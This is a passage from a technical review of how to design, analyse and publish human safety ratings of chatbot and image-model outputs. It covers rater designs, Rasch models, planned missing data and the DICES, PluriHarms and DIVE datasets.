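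This calculation assumes that raters' mistakes don't distort the averages, and an average doesn't capture the whole spread of judgments with more than two options. It also doesn't help with a model that can be run only a few times, such as an agent that takes hours per task. But for filters that output probabilities, the claim that distribution-sensitive evaluation needs dozens of raters per item is too strong.

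### Assumptions that new ratings could test

Nobody in these studies collected new ratings to check that the recommended plans work. Pandita and colleagues explain that a proper check would require several datasets with more ratings than the analysis calls for, which their laboratory could not afford. The simulations also use many more raters per item than the data behind them, with the densely rated DICES as the main exception. For example, the estimate that KL-divergence needs 200 ratings per toxicity comment comes from curves fitted to comments with five ratings each.

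The simulator also draws each item's ratings independently, as if no one rated more than one item. The plan for six DICES conversations with 80 ratings each would then need 480 people. In practice, 80 people would probably rate all six, so one person's strictness would affect six ratings. Homan and colleagues say the assumption is valid for a very large pool where each person rates at most one item, and that they set the problem aside to focus on variation in responses.

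Assuming that ratings are independent could make a dataset look more informative than it is, and even the advice about accuracy may depend on how the simulation generates ratings. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from fitted curves, and accuracy on DICES did best with 40 ratings per conversation, not one.

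## Crossed, batched and sparse rating designs

Most raters judge many items, so the amount of information in a test's ratings depends on who gave them as well as on N and K.

### Four ways to spend 5,000 ratings

Suppose raters mark replies "unsafe" (1) or "safe" (0), and a pilot gave variance components of 0.05 for items, 0.02 for rater strictness and 0.15 for the residual, which mixes raters' views of particular replies with error. These invented figures correspond to about a third of ratings being "unsafe", with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in how often each rater chooses "unsafe".

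| Design | Replies | Raters | Ratings per reply | Replies per rater | Replies two raters share | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, few raters | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.064 |
| Crossed, many raters | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0.030 |
| Batched, ten batches | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 100 or none | 0.022 |
| Sparse | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 100 | about 8 | 0.022 |

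The standard errors come from a formula that Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derived for any pattern of ratings, however irregular. With B ratings in total, the variance of the average is

(ν(i) × σ²(i) + ν(r) × σ²(r) + σ²(ir,e)) / B.

ν(r) is the average, over all ratings, of the number of ratings given by the same rater. ν(i) is the same average for items. In the sparse design, every rater gave 100 ratings and every reply received five, so the variance is (5 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.02 + 0.15) / 5,000 = 0.00048.

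With only five raters, ν(r) is 1,000, and strictness causes 98% of the variance. Using 50 raters on 100 replies reduces that problem, but the small sample of replies then causes about half of the remaining variance. No crossed design with 5,000 ratings gets below 0.030, because adding raters always means removing replies. A sparse design avoids this trade-off because K no longer has to equal the number of raters, so it can have both 1,000 replies and 50 raters.

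Hiring 500 raters to judge ten replies each would reduce the standard error further, to 0.011. Keeping 50 raters and spreading their ratings over 5,000 replies, with one rating per reply, would only reduce it from 0.022 to 0.021. The earlier argument assumed a different rater for every reply, and much of the benefit of single ratings disappears when a small team does all the work.

Uneven workloads have the opposite effect. If five of the 50 raters gave half of all ratings, ν(r) would rise from 100 to 278 and the standard error to 0.035, higher than in the crossed design with 50 raters. This can easily happen on websites that let people take as many tasks as they like. Riley and colleagues recommend giving all raters an equal share, even though this takes longer because fast raters have to stop early.

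At three minutes per judgment, every design in the table takes 250 hours of rating. Five raters would each spend 50 hours reading possibly harmful replies, while 50 raters would each spend five. Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty give fatigue as one reason not to have every rater judge everything in *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*. The variance formula leaves fatigue out, so it probably makes the five-rater design look better than it is. But 50 raters need ten times as much recruiting and training as five.

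The designs also need different numbers of replies. If a reply costs $9 and a rating $1, the crossed design with 50 raters costs $5,900 and the sparse one $14,000. But for $5,900, the same 50 raters could give five ratings to each of 421 replies, with a standard error of 0.024. So even when replies are fairly expensive, the sparse design estimates the average more precisely for the same money.

### What crossing gives in return

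An evaluator who wants to study the raters, or opinion on a particular reply, has good reason to pay for a crossed design. For example, fifty ratings of the ginger tea reply show how opinion splits far more precisely than five.

Crossing also allows direct comparisons between raters. If two raters agree on 70% of replies, the standard error of their measured agreement is about 5 points when they share 100 replies and 16 points when they share eight. In a batched design, two raters share either a whole batch or nothing, and only 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs share a batch.

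Patterns across replies are even harder to see in sparse data. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the people who object to the tea reply also object to another reply that gives casual medical advice. In the crossed design, all 50 raters judged both replies. In the sparse design, the expected number who judged both is about 0.5, so the evaluator would have to pool many pairs of replies to see the pattern.

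A study can rank two chatbots without full crossing, but each rater should judge both. Suppose the 1,000 replies are two chatbots' answers to 500 prompts. If 25 raters judged only the first chatbot and 25 others only the second, differences in the raters' strictness alone would add a standard error of 4 points to the comparison. If each rater instead judged both chatbots' answers to every prompt they saw, strictness would cancel out, even if no rater saw more than a tenth of the prompts.

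Riley and colleagues call this arrangement "pseudo-side-by-side" because raters still see one output at a time. In their translation data, they compared it with unrestricted assignment and with a scheme that gave each rater equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents. That scheme spreads each rater's general strictness evenly across systems, but a rater with firm views about one kind of document could still penalize whichever system's translations of it they were given. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend pseudo-side-by-side assignment.

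They only weakly recommend correcting scores afterwards by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This correction helped most in studies that ignored their other advice. It can distort the scores when raters have judged different material, because subtracting the average of a rater who received an unusually harmful batch removes real differences in harm along with the effect of the rater's strictness.

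### Why raters need shared items

The batched and sparse designs estimate the overall average equally well, because the formula depends only on how often each rater and reply appears. They differ when the evaluator compares parts of the test.

If five raters judge 100 replies about medicine and five others judge 100 about weapons, the difference between the two average ratings will have a standard error of 9 points, even if the two sets are equally harmful. Nearly all of that error comes from differences in how strict the raters are. Adding replies would hardly reduce it, because the same five people would still judge each set. If 50 raters each judged ten replies from each set instead, the standard error would be 2.4 points.

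As in any batched design, the ratings can't show whether the replies or the raters cause such a gap. If the medical replies were 0.2 less harmful and their raters 0.2 stricter, every predicted rating would stay the same. In *Judging Plans and Facets*, a guide to software for analysing judges' scores, Linacre (1997) calls unlinked groups of ratings *disconnected subsets*.

Shared replies remove the ambiguity. If raters A and B judge one reply in common, and B and C judge another, the analyst can compare A with C through B. Each step adds the noise of two more ratings, so comparisons through long chains are imprecise. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a chain of 99 raters, each of whom judged four pieces of music, two shared with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two with the first, so the chain formed a loop that connected all the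 raters. But comparing raters on opposite sides of the loop through shared pieces alone gives about seven times the standard error of comparing two raters who judged the same four pieces.

A rating design can connect judges even if no item is rated twice. In one of Linacre's examples, 12 judges could score three essays by each of 32 students. Full crossing takes 1,152 ratings, a rotating plan takes 180, and a minimal plan takes 96, with one judge per essay. The minimal plan stays connected because different judges score each student's three essays, and the model assumes that a student has one level of ability. A safety test could treat the chatbot as the student, but only if raters judge several of its replies and the analyst accepts that it has one underlying level of harmfulness. Even then, a plan this sparse would give imprecise estimates.

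Randomly assigning replies to batches should make the batches about equally harmful, so the analyst can treat differences between their average ratings mostly as differences in rater strictness. Linacre describes this assumption as one way to make disconnected data usable, but it isn't safe when batches follow topics, dates or countries. It is better to check for disconnected groups during collection and move a few raters between panels.

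### Many-facet Rasch models

Once raters are linked, a *many-facet Rasch model* can estimate their strictness and the replies' harmfulness together. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − γ,

where p is the probability that a particular rater calls a particular reply unsafe, θ is the reply's harmfulness and γ is the rater's reluctance to say "unsafe". The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and its unit is the *logit*. For a reply with θ = 1, a rater with γ = 0 says "unsafe" 73% of the time, and a rater with γ = 2 says so 27% of the time. Tests with several questions or more than two answers subtract a further term for each question and each step of the scale.

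Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, fitted such a model to a crossed subset of DICES with five raters, 100 conversations and six safety questions. The raters most and least willing to report harm differed by 2.49 logits, a twelvefold difference in odds. When the most willing rater had a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers, the least willing had about an 8% chance. High scores meant harm, so the "most severe" rater in the model's terms was the one who reported the least harm. Each rater still applied their own standard fairly consistently.

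The analysis also found that the six questions measured more than one thing. After accounting for harmfulness, question difficulty and rater strictness, answers to different questions still followed different patterns, so a single harm score combining misinformation, bias and political content could be misleading. Five raters are too few to represent all 123 in the dataset, but the result is a good reason to model each kind of harm separately.

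In a much larger application, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) combined ten survey questions into one hate speech score and used the model's fit statistics to find and remove poor raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that the resulting collection has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters, which is too large for a crossed design in which every rater rates every comment. The original scoring scale was based on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 sets of ratings.

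For an evaluator interested in disagreement, the model has two drawbacks. It gives each rater a single level of strictness, so it represents a rater who is strict only about medical advice as moderately strict about everything, plus noise. It also adjusts scores to a rater of average strictness, which removes lasting differences in strictness even though they are real disagreement. The adjusted score can therefore differ from the average across all raters. For example, suppose a reply has θ = 1 and the population is split evenly between γ = −2 and γ = 2. A rater of average strictness, γ = 0, would say "unsafe" 73% of the time, but only 61% of the population's ratings would be "unsafe".

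Wind, Jones and Grajeda (2023), in *Does Sparseness Matter?*, compared the Rasch model with generalizability theory on simulated sparse data. Both gave useful information about rating quality, but the Rasch model made it easier to identify biased raters and raters who kept to the middle of the scale. It is therefore useful for checking raters even when the evaluator reports unadjusted averages.

### Leaving out ratings on purpose

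In a *planned missing data* design, researchers deliberately leave some combinations of rater and item unrated. Gaps chosen in advance are unrelated to what the missing ratings would have been, so they do less harm than gaps left by raters who skipped upsetting replies.

The most regular version is a *balanced incomplete block design*, in which every reply has the same number of raters, every rater has the same workload, and every pair of raters shares the same number of replies. With seven raters, A to G, and seven replies, the evaluator could assign the trios ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC. Each pair of raters then shares exactly one reply, and the design uses 21 ratings instead of the 49 needed for every rater to judge every reply.

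With R raters, K ratings per reply and λ shared replies per pair, the number of replies must satisfy

N × K × (K − 1) = λ × R × (R − 1).

With 50 raters and five ratings per reply, a balanced design in which every pair of raters shares eight replies (λ = 8) has 980 replies, and each rater judges 98 of them. This uses 4,900 of the 5,000 ratings. Exact balance is convenient but not essential, because random assignment with equal workloads comes close. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* gives a simpler rule for linking raters, which is to use at least two per case and keep changing the combinations.

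In *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove simulated how well designs with planned missing ratings estimate interrater reliability. They were planning a study of Dutch officials who assess young offenders, with a budget of 384 ratings. They tried teams of two, four or eight raters per case, and up to eight cases per rater. Although 83% to 99% of the possible ratings were missing, the estimates had almost no bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true reliability 94% of the time. The intervals were about 0.20 wide on average for teams of two or four, and 0.23 for teams of eight.

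Overlap between teams made little difference in these simulations because Jorgensen and colleagues were estimating *how much* raters vary. That can be estimated from many separate teams, just as the variation in height between siblings can be estimated from many separate families. Links are still needed to tell whether one particular rater is stricter than another, or whether a reply in one batch is worse than a reply in another.

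DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found that when most replies get only one rating, the best way to connect raters is to have all of them judge one common set. Each of the 50 raters could judge the same 20 replies and then 80 replies that no one else sees. The 4,000 single ratings would give an average harm rate with a standard error of 0.021, and the common set would show how opinion splits on 20 replies. This design needs 4,020 replies, so it makes sense only if replies are easy to produce.

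### How much overlap is enough

Linacre suggested using at least five shared raters and five shared tasks to link two tests, but gave no evidence for those numbers. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, tested the rule by simulation. In each simulated test, raters judged examinees' performance on tasks, much as they would judge chatbots' answers to prompts. A later test reused some of the raters and tasks. Uto counted the link as sufficient if the estimates were about as accurate as they would have been if both groups of examinees had come from the same distribution.

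| Examinees | Share of ratings missing | Shared raters plus shared tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | About 4 |
| 100 | 80% | About 6 |
| 1,000 | 80% | About 10 |
| 1,000 | 90% | About 12 |

If some raters' strictness or some tasks' difficulty changed between tests, one or two more were needed. Few safety tests compare 100 chatbots, let alone 1,000, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they show that sparser designs need stronger links. Sparse data are also less precise, even when the link is sufficient. With 100 examinees, ten tasks and ten raters, the typical error was about twice as large with 80% of ratings missing as with none.

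In *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, Wind and Jones (2018) found in simulations that shrinking the linking set had little effect on estimates for examinees and tasks, and somewhat more on estimates for raters. An evaluator who only wants to score replies can therefore use fewer links than one who wants to study the raters.

When groups of raters have few scored items in common, adjusting for differences in strictness can make scores less accurate than leaving them raw. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated practical exams at medical schools whose examiners never see one another's students. To link the schools, examiners also scored videos of a few shared performances. When the schools were equally strict, Rasch adjustment increased the average error by 2% if 80% of examiners scored four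 videos each, and by 22% if half of them scored two each. When the schools' strictness differed by 5%, 10% or 20% of the scale, adjustment with four videos each reduced the error by 17%, 44% and 71%, respectively.

Estimates of a rater's strictness contain error. In the running example, the variance of strictness is 0.02. If an evaluator measures a rater's strictness on k linking replies whose average ratings are well known, the estimate has an error variance of 0.15/k. Subtracting the estimate from the rater's scores removes more noise than it adds only if k is at least eight. With 20 linking replies, the subtraction reduces the variance due to strictness by about 60% overall. Analysts can reduce the risk of adding noise by shrinking uncertain estimates towards zero, but shrinking can't supply information that is missing from the linking replies.

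The choice of linking replies matters as well as their number. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* reanalysed real exam scores and found that adjustments based on two videos had an average correlation of 0.85 with those based on all four. The adjustments also varied with which two videos the analysts used. Replies that everyone calls unsafe make poor links because strict and lenient raters rate them the same. Borderline replies reveal more about strictness, but their ratings also contain more error.

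### Resampling real raters

The simulations that recommended dozens of ratings per item treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In a May 2026 study, Pandita and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters by resampling real ratings in three ways.

1. *Same raters throughout.* Draw a set of items and a set of raters, and use those raters' answers on every item. This requires a crossed dataset.
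2. *Raters drawn item by item.* Draw the items, then draw raters separately for each one. A strict person may appear on one item and be absent from the next, so strictness averages out as if everyone were new.
3. *Batches kept together.* Draw whole batches, then items within each batch, then one set of raters for the batch.

Each method produced a table of human ratings and a second table, from a fresh draw of raters, to represent an ideal model A. Model B came from another draw, with a fraction of its answers randomly changed. The researchers tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and between one and 100 ratings per item, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The results table gives the smallest total that reached a p-value below 0.05 when 30% of model B's answers were changed, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets. Here mean absolute error compares the whole spread of answers.

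| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Wins | KL-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, item by item | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |
| DICES, same raters | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |
| Toxicity, item by item | 500 (1) | 500 (9) | 500 (4) | 500 (1) |
| Toxicity, batches kept | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 2,500 (4) | 2,500 (40) |
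| D3code, item by item | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |

On the crossed part of DICES, keeping track of raters raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 at 5,000 ratings, and the p-value for mean absolute error from 0.020 to 0.032 at 1,000. Both stayed below 0.05, so the required totals did not change. The totals did change when the researchers made the models more alike by altering only a fifth of model B's answers. Mean absolute error then needed 2,500 ratings instead of 1,000, and wins needed 5,000 instead of 2,500. Accuracy needed 25,000 with item-by-item draws and did not reach significance even at 50,000 with the same raters throughout.

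The batches in the Stanford toxicity data had a larger effect. Keeping each batch together raised the total number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tested only a few totals, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold, but the total needed rose on all eight metrics they tried.

These results are strong evidence that ignoring repeated raters makes a test look more sensitive than it is, but weaker evidence about the best K. Each p-value is the lowest that any K produced, so an evaluator who fixed K in advance would often get a higher one. Drawing 100 raters with replacement from the 123 in DICES yields only about 69 different people. The toxicity comments have five raters each, so a simulated panel of 20 counts each rater four times on average. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity,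 which suggests that the low values of K for toxicity partly reflect the small pool of raters.

The ideal model is another source of doubt because its answers come from a panel of people whose habits persist across items, and B's answers come from a different panel. A real filter has no such panel, so some of the extra uncertainty may not arise when evaluators compare two filters.

The study did not test any dataset with all three methods, because only DICES allowed the first and only the toxicity data had batches. It used D3code only with item-by-item draws, so its results for that dataset don't show the effect of tracking raters. The researchers did not simulate sparse designs with overlapping raters, which estimate an average harm rate well, and they say their methods may need adapting for such designs.

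### Publishing rater identifiers

To make any of these checks, an analyst needs to know which ratings came from the same person. A public file might have five ratings on each of 1,000 replies and no information about raters. The standard error of the average is 0.064 if five people gave all the ratings, 0.022 if 50 people shared the work equally, and 0.011 if 500 did. An analyst who treats the ratings as independent will report about 0.007 in every case.

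Owen's method resamples raters and items separately, then keeps the ratings that the chosen raters gave to the chosen items. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method is exactly right for such data, but this one only slightly overstates the uncertainty. For the sparse design it would give a standard error of about 0.024 instead of 0.022. It can be used without a model of how raters behave, as long as the data include a column identifying the rater.

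That column should contain a *persistent anonymous identifier*, a random code that stays the same for each rater across the dataset. With it, other researchers can find disconnected groups, estimate how strict each rater is, spot raters who gave the same answer to everything, and see whether a few raters supplied most of the ratings. Pandita and colleagues needed such codes and say the shortage of datasets that include them limited their study most. Publishers should also record batches and rating order, which can reveal fatigue.

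The codes carry some privacy risk, because a rater's many answers, combined with age, ethnicity and location, might identify them. Publishers can reduce the risk by using new codes for each dataset, keeping the codes separate from payment accounts and reporting personal details in broad categories. Using codes adds almost no work, since whoever pays the raters already has to know who did which work.

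## Safety datasets with dozens of ratings per item

A few research teams have collected enough ratings per safety item to check the calculations and simulations against real people's judgments. The main datasets are DICES (conversations with a chatbot), PluriHarms (requests to a chatbot), and DIVE (generated images).

### Items, questions and raters

Aroyo and colleagues built DICES by drawing two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke Google's LaMDA chatbot into unsafe replies. In DICES-350, each of 123 US raters judged all 350 conversations. In DICES-990, 173 raters in the US and India each judged only some of the 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

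Raters of DICES-350 answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. Eight were about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation and two about other breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Aroyo and colleagues counted the whole rating as unsafe if any answer was "yes", and otherwise as unsure if any answer was "unsure". Under this rule, a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions, at random, would call about 15% of harmless replies unsafe.

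Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked people to judge requests rather than replies, assuming the AI would answer helpfully and accurately. A language model first rewrote 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark at 11 levels of harm. In a series about guns, the mildest version asks how to buy one legally, a middle version asks about private sales with no questions asked, and the most extreme asks for a guide to smuggling. An algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts to cover many kinds of harm, with 64% coming from the three middle levels. One hundred people in the US each scored all 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

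The DIVE dataset, introduced in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,000 prompts, each paired with the image a model generated from it. The pairs come from a public challenge to obtain harmful images using innocent-looking prompts. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

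The table also includes D3code, the cross-cultural set of offensiveness ratings used in the earlier simulations. *GRASP* (2023), a study of disagreement between groups, reports that D3code has about 24 ratings per item.

| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | Design | Raters | Margin of error for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 (104 after filtering) | Crossed | 123 in the US | ±10 points |
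| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 60–70 | Sparse | 173 in the US and India | ±12 points |
| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 | Crossed | 100 in the US | ±10 points |
| DIVE | 1,000 prompts with images | About 32 | Sparse | 637 in the US and UK | ±17 points |
| D3code | 4,554 texts | About 24 | Sparse | 4,309 in 21 countries | ±20 points |

The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a yes-or-no question when opinion is evenly divided. Even the dataset with the most ratings per item has too few to distinguish a 45/55 split from a 55/45 split on a single item.

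Collecting many ratings per item can be fairly cheap when the items are short. Li and colleagues paid $15 an hour, and the median participant took 65 minutes to score 150 prompts and complete several questionnaires, so each rating cost about 11 cents. Ratings in DIVE cost about 45 cents each. Conversations take longer to rate. Raters spent a median of two minutes per conversation in DICES-350, so a typical rater would have needed nearly 12 hours to judge all 350.

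### How much people disagreed

After Aroyo and colleagues removed raters they considered unreliable, about 60% of the ratings in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for DICES, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Rastogi and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.24 for DIVE.

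Alpha measures agreement between individual raters, so adding raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't tend to raise it. Such low agreement therefore doesn't mean that the datasets have too few raters. The Stanford toxicity comments, with only five ratings each, have a similar alpha of 0.27.

Adding raters makes averages more stable. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) randomly split the DICES-350 raters into two halves and compared the share of each half that called each conversation unsafe. The shares from the two halves correlated at 0.95, so a second panel of similar people would rank the conversations in almost the same order.

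This stability is not evidence that the dissenters held settled opinions, because both halves would also show the same pattern if some conversations were confusing and raters made more mistakes on them. DICES-350 has exactly one rating per rater per conversation, so it can't be used to measure how often raters would have changed their ratings if asked again.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how opinion was spread across conversations. If an average of one third of raters call a conversation unsafe and a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, the share calling a conversation unsafe has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. A beta distribution with this average and spread (parameters 1 and 2) implies that at least a fifth of raters disagreed with the majority on about 60% of conversations. It also implies that the split was closer than 60/40 on 20% of conversations,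 and that only about 10% had less than 5% dissent. A count from the raw ratings would be better, because the real distribution may have a different shape.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes one of the closely divided conversations, which touched on lynching. Among the raters, 61% of women and 55% of men judged the conversation unsafe.

In PluriHarms, the harm level assigned to a prompt correlated with people's ratings at 0.59. Raters disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the scale up to level 0.8. In Li and colleagues' regressions, features of the prompts, such as the kind of harm and the values at stake, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Rater traits, including age, education, politics, empathy and moral values, explained only 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits.

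The 2% figure measures how well these traits predict ratings, not how much raters differed. Two people with the same age, education and politics can still judge a prompt differently. A regression that used a language model's internal representation of each prompt explained only 39% of the variation. The remaining 61% includes variation from raters' strictness, their views of particular prompts, their mistakes, and any differences between prompts that the regression missed. Because the design is crossed, an analyst with the individual ratings could estimate the variance due to strictness directly.

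### Reducing the panel to three or five

Movva and colleagues also measured how well small panels reproduce the average rating from all the DICES-350 raters. The median correlation with that average was 0.51 for a single rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters.

These results agree closely with the Spearman–Brown formula. Each half of the pool contained 56 people, and a correlation of 0.95 between the halves implies that one rating has a reliability of 0.25. A panel's expected correlation with average opinion is the square root of its reliability, which gives 0.50 for one rater and 0.71 for three. The formula seems to work for real safety ratings, at least when ranking conversations by how many people object to them. Under the formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take 12 raters and 0.9 would take 27.

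The next table extends the calculation to other panel sizes. The last two columns use the beta curve, so they are estimates.

| Raters (K) | Correlation with average opinion | Conversations with a unanimous panel | Majority label matches the population's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 75% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 50% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 33% | 84% |
| 11 | 0.89 | 17% | 89% |
| 25 | 0.94 | 8% | 92% |

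With three raters, half of the conversations would appear uncontroversial, although only about a tenth come close to unanimity in the population. Labelling every conversation "safe" would match a single rater's accuracy, because under this curve most people would call 75% of the conversations safe. Five raters would improve on that accuracy by only nine percentage points. On the conversation about lynching, which about 58% of raters called unsafe, roughly 35% of five-person panels would produce the label "safe".

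Rastogi and colleagues imitated the usual panel of five by repeatedly drawing five of DIVE's responses to each image from one demographic group and five from everyone else. They then checked whether the two averages fell on opposite sides of a threshold for "unsafe". Two random panels will often differ by luck, so they counted only images on which the same difference appeared in at least 50 of 100 runs. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. An evaluator with one panel of five could not have identified these images, because a single draw doesn't show which differences would recur.

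### Crowd majorities and expert labels

A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation in DICES-350, and a pool of five experts checked each label. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Hiring more raters would not have closed this gap, because with 104 ratings the majority label already matches the population's majority view about 98% of the time, even when opinion is split 60/40. The experts were applying a different standard or noticing things that most of the crowd missed.

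Using a majority vote may explain part of the 26-point gap between the experts' and the crowd's shares of unsafe labels. If 40% of people object to a reply, its majority label is "safe", but a company might reasonably decide not to let its chatbot say it. Under the beta curve, labelling a conversation unsafe when at least 30% of raters object would raise the crowd's share of unsafe labels from 25% to 49%. That increase is close to the gap, though this threshold and the experts might pick out different conversations. Evaluators can test several thresholds only if they collect many ratings per item and keep more than the majority label.

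In DIVE, the crowd considered many images harmful that trained policy raters had not called unsafe, especially images involving bias. Five policy raters had judged each image earlier, and only 24% of the images were called unsafe by at least three of the five. Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each crowd member's two harm scores, then compared the most common of these scores with the policy raters' verdict. This difference and the evidence that perceptions of harm vary between demographic groups are DIVE's main results for safety testing. The difference doesn't contradict DICES, because the two studies used different material and turned the crowd's ratings into a verdict in different ways.

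### What quality filters remove

Before analysing disagreement, researchers usually remove raters who seem careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters (15%) from DICES-350 and 13 from DICES-990. Their reasons included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. To find fast raters, they counted how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time.

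These are sensible warning signs, but the filter changed the panel's composition. It removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. It also removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latinx raters. With several groups to compare, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Even so, a study that recruits a balanced panel should check that the panel is still balanced after filtering.

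Other researchers use different versions of the data. *GRASP* uses the 104 remaining raters, Movva and colleagues use 112, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* describes all 123.

Filtering raters by opinion is riskier than filtering them by speed. Suppose 100 people judge the ginger tea reply. Ninety are careful, and 20 of those call it unsafe. The other ten answer at random, and five of them call it unsafe. The recorded share of "unsafe" ratings is 25%, close to the 22% among careful raters. Now suppose the evaluator removes the 20 people who most often disagree with the majority across the whole test, and these are the ten careless raters and ten of the careful raters who called the reply unsafe. The recorded share falls to 12.5%, much further from 22% than before, even though every careless rater is gone.

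DIVE's filter shows how hard this problem is to avoid. Each rater saw five harmless images as attention checks, such as a photo of a dog, and was supposed to mark them "not at all harmful". Someone who chose that answer for everything would pass, so Rastogi and colleagues also flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. But most professional policy raters had judged 76% of the images safe. A rater who agreed with that majority on every image would choose "not harmful" about 38 times in 50 and be flagged.

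Reviewers examined a flagged rater's timing, comments and pattern of answers before deciding whether to remove them, and could keep a rater because of thoughtful comments. This is a useful safeguard, but it favours people who write comments. A lenient rater who saw nothing to comment on would look much like someone who wasn't paying attention.

The attention checks in PluriHarms depended less on opinion. Li and colleagues added three prompts with instructions to give a score within a stated range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed any of them. People with unusual views about harm can pass these checks as easily as anyone else, but the checks identify only people who aren't reading. Ghafouri and colleagues later found inconsistent raters among the 100 who had passed.

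To avoid removing real minority opinions, evaluators should therefore first check raters with questions whose correct answers don't depend on views about harm. Including both clearly harmful and clearly harmless items can expose raters who always choose the same end of the scale. Publishing the excluded ratings with a flag, as Aroyo and colleagues did, lets others check whether a result depends on the filter.

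### Items selected for disagreement

None of these three datasets shows how often people disagree about ordinary AI output, because their creators selected difficult material. The conversations in DICES came from attempts to provoke the chatbot, and Aroyo and colleagues balanced DICES-350 between conversations labeled safe and unsafe. In PluriHarms, only 2% of the prompts were meant to come from the two ends of the harm scale.

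DIVE shows the effect of selection most clearly, because Rastogi and colleagues published the votes on the images before and after it. Each image in the original collection had six votes, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters. The researchers prioritized images with three unsafe votes, then two, four, one, five and six, in that order.

| Unsafe votes out of six | Original collection (5,219 images) | DIVE (1,000 images) |
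|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 37% |
| 2 to 4 | 17% | 53% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 44% | 6% |

Based on these votes, two randomly chosen policy raters would disagree about whether an image was unsafe 10% of the time in the original collection and 29% of the time in DIVE. The raters and their votes were the same, so the selection of images alone nearly tripled the rate. Even the 10% does not estimate disagreement in everyday use, because every image in the original collection came from an attempt to produce something harmful.

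Selecting borderline items also makes raters look less reliable, as generalizability theory predicts. For comparison, Li and colleagues included three plainly harmful prompts, which scored 92 on average, and three plainly harmless ones, which averaged 7, so the same people would have shown high agreement on a test made up of such prompts.

Choosing items for their close votes and then keeping those votes in the evaluation also exaggerates disagreement. When 20% of a population objects to an item, a panel of five will split three to two about 26% of the time, so a search for close votes picks up many items that are less contested than they appear. Rastogi and colleagues avoided this by collecting new ratings from different people after choosing the images.

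An evaluator who knows the selection rates can partly correct for selection. DIVE includes 75% of the images with three unsafe votes but only 2.4% of those with six, so an evaluator estimating a rate for the original collection would count each image in the first group as 1.3 images and each in the second as 42. The estimate would be imprecise because the 55 images with six unsafe votes would have to represent 2,308. The correction should also account for the quotas that Rastogi and colleagues set for each topic. A language model wrote the prompts in PluriHarms, so that dataset has no natural population to correct towards.

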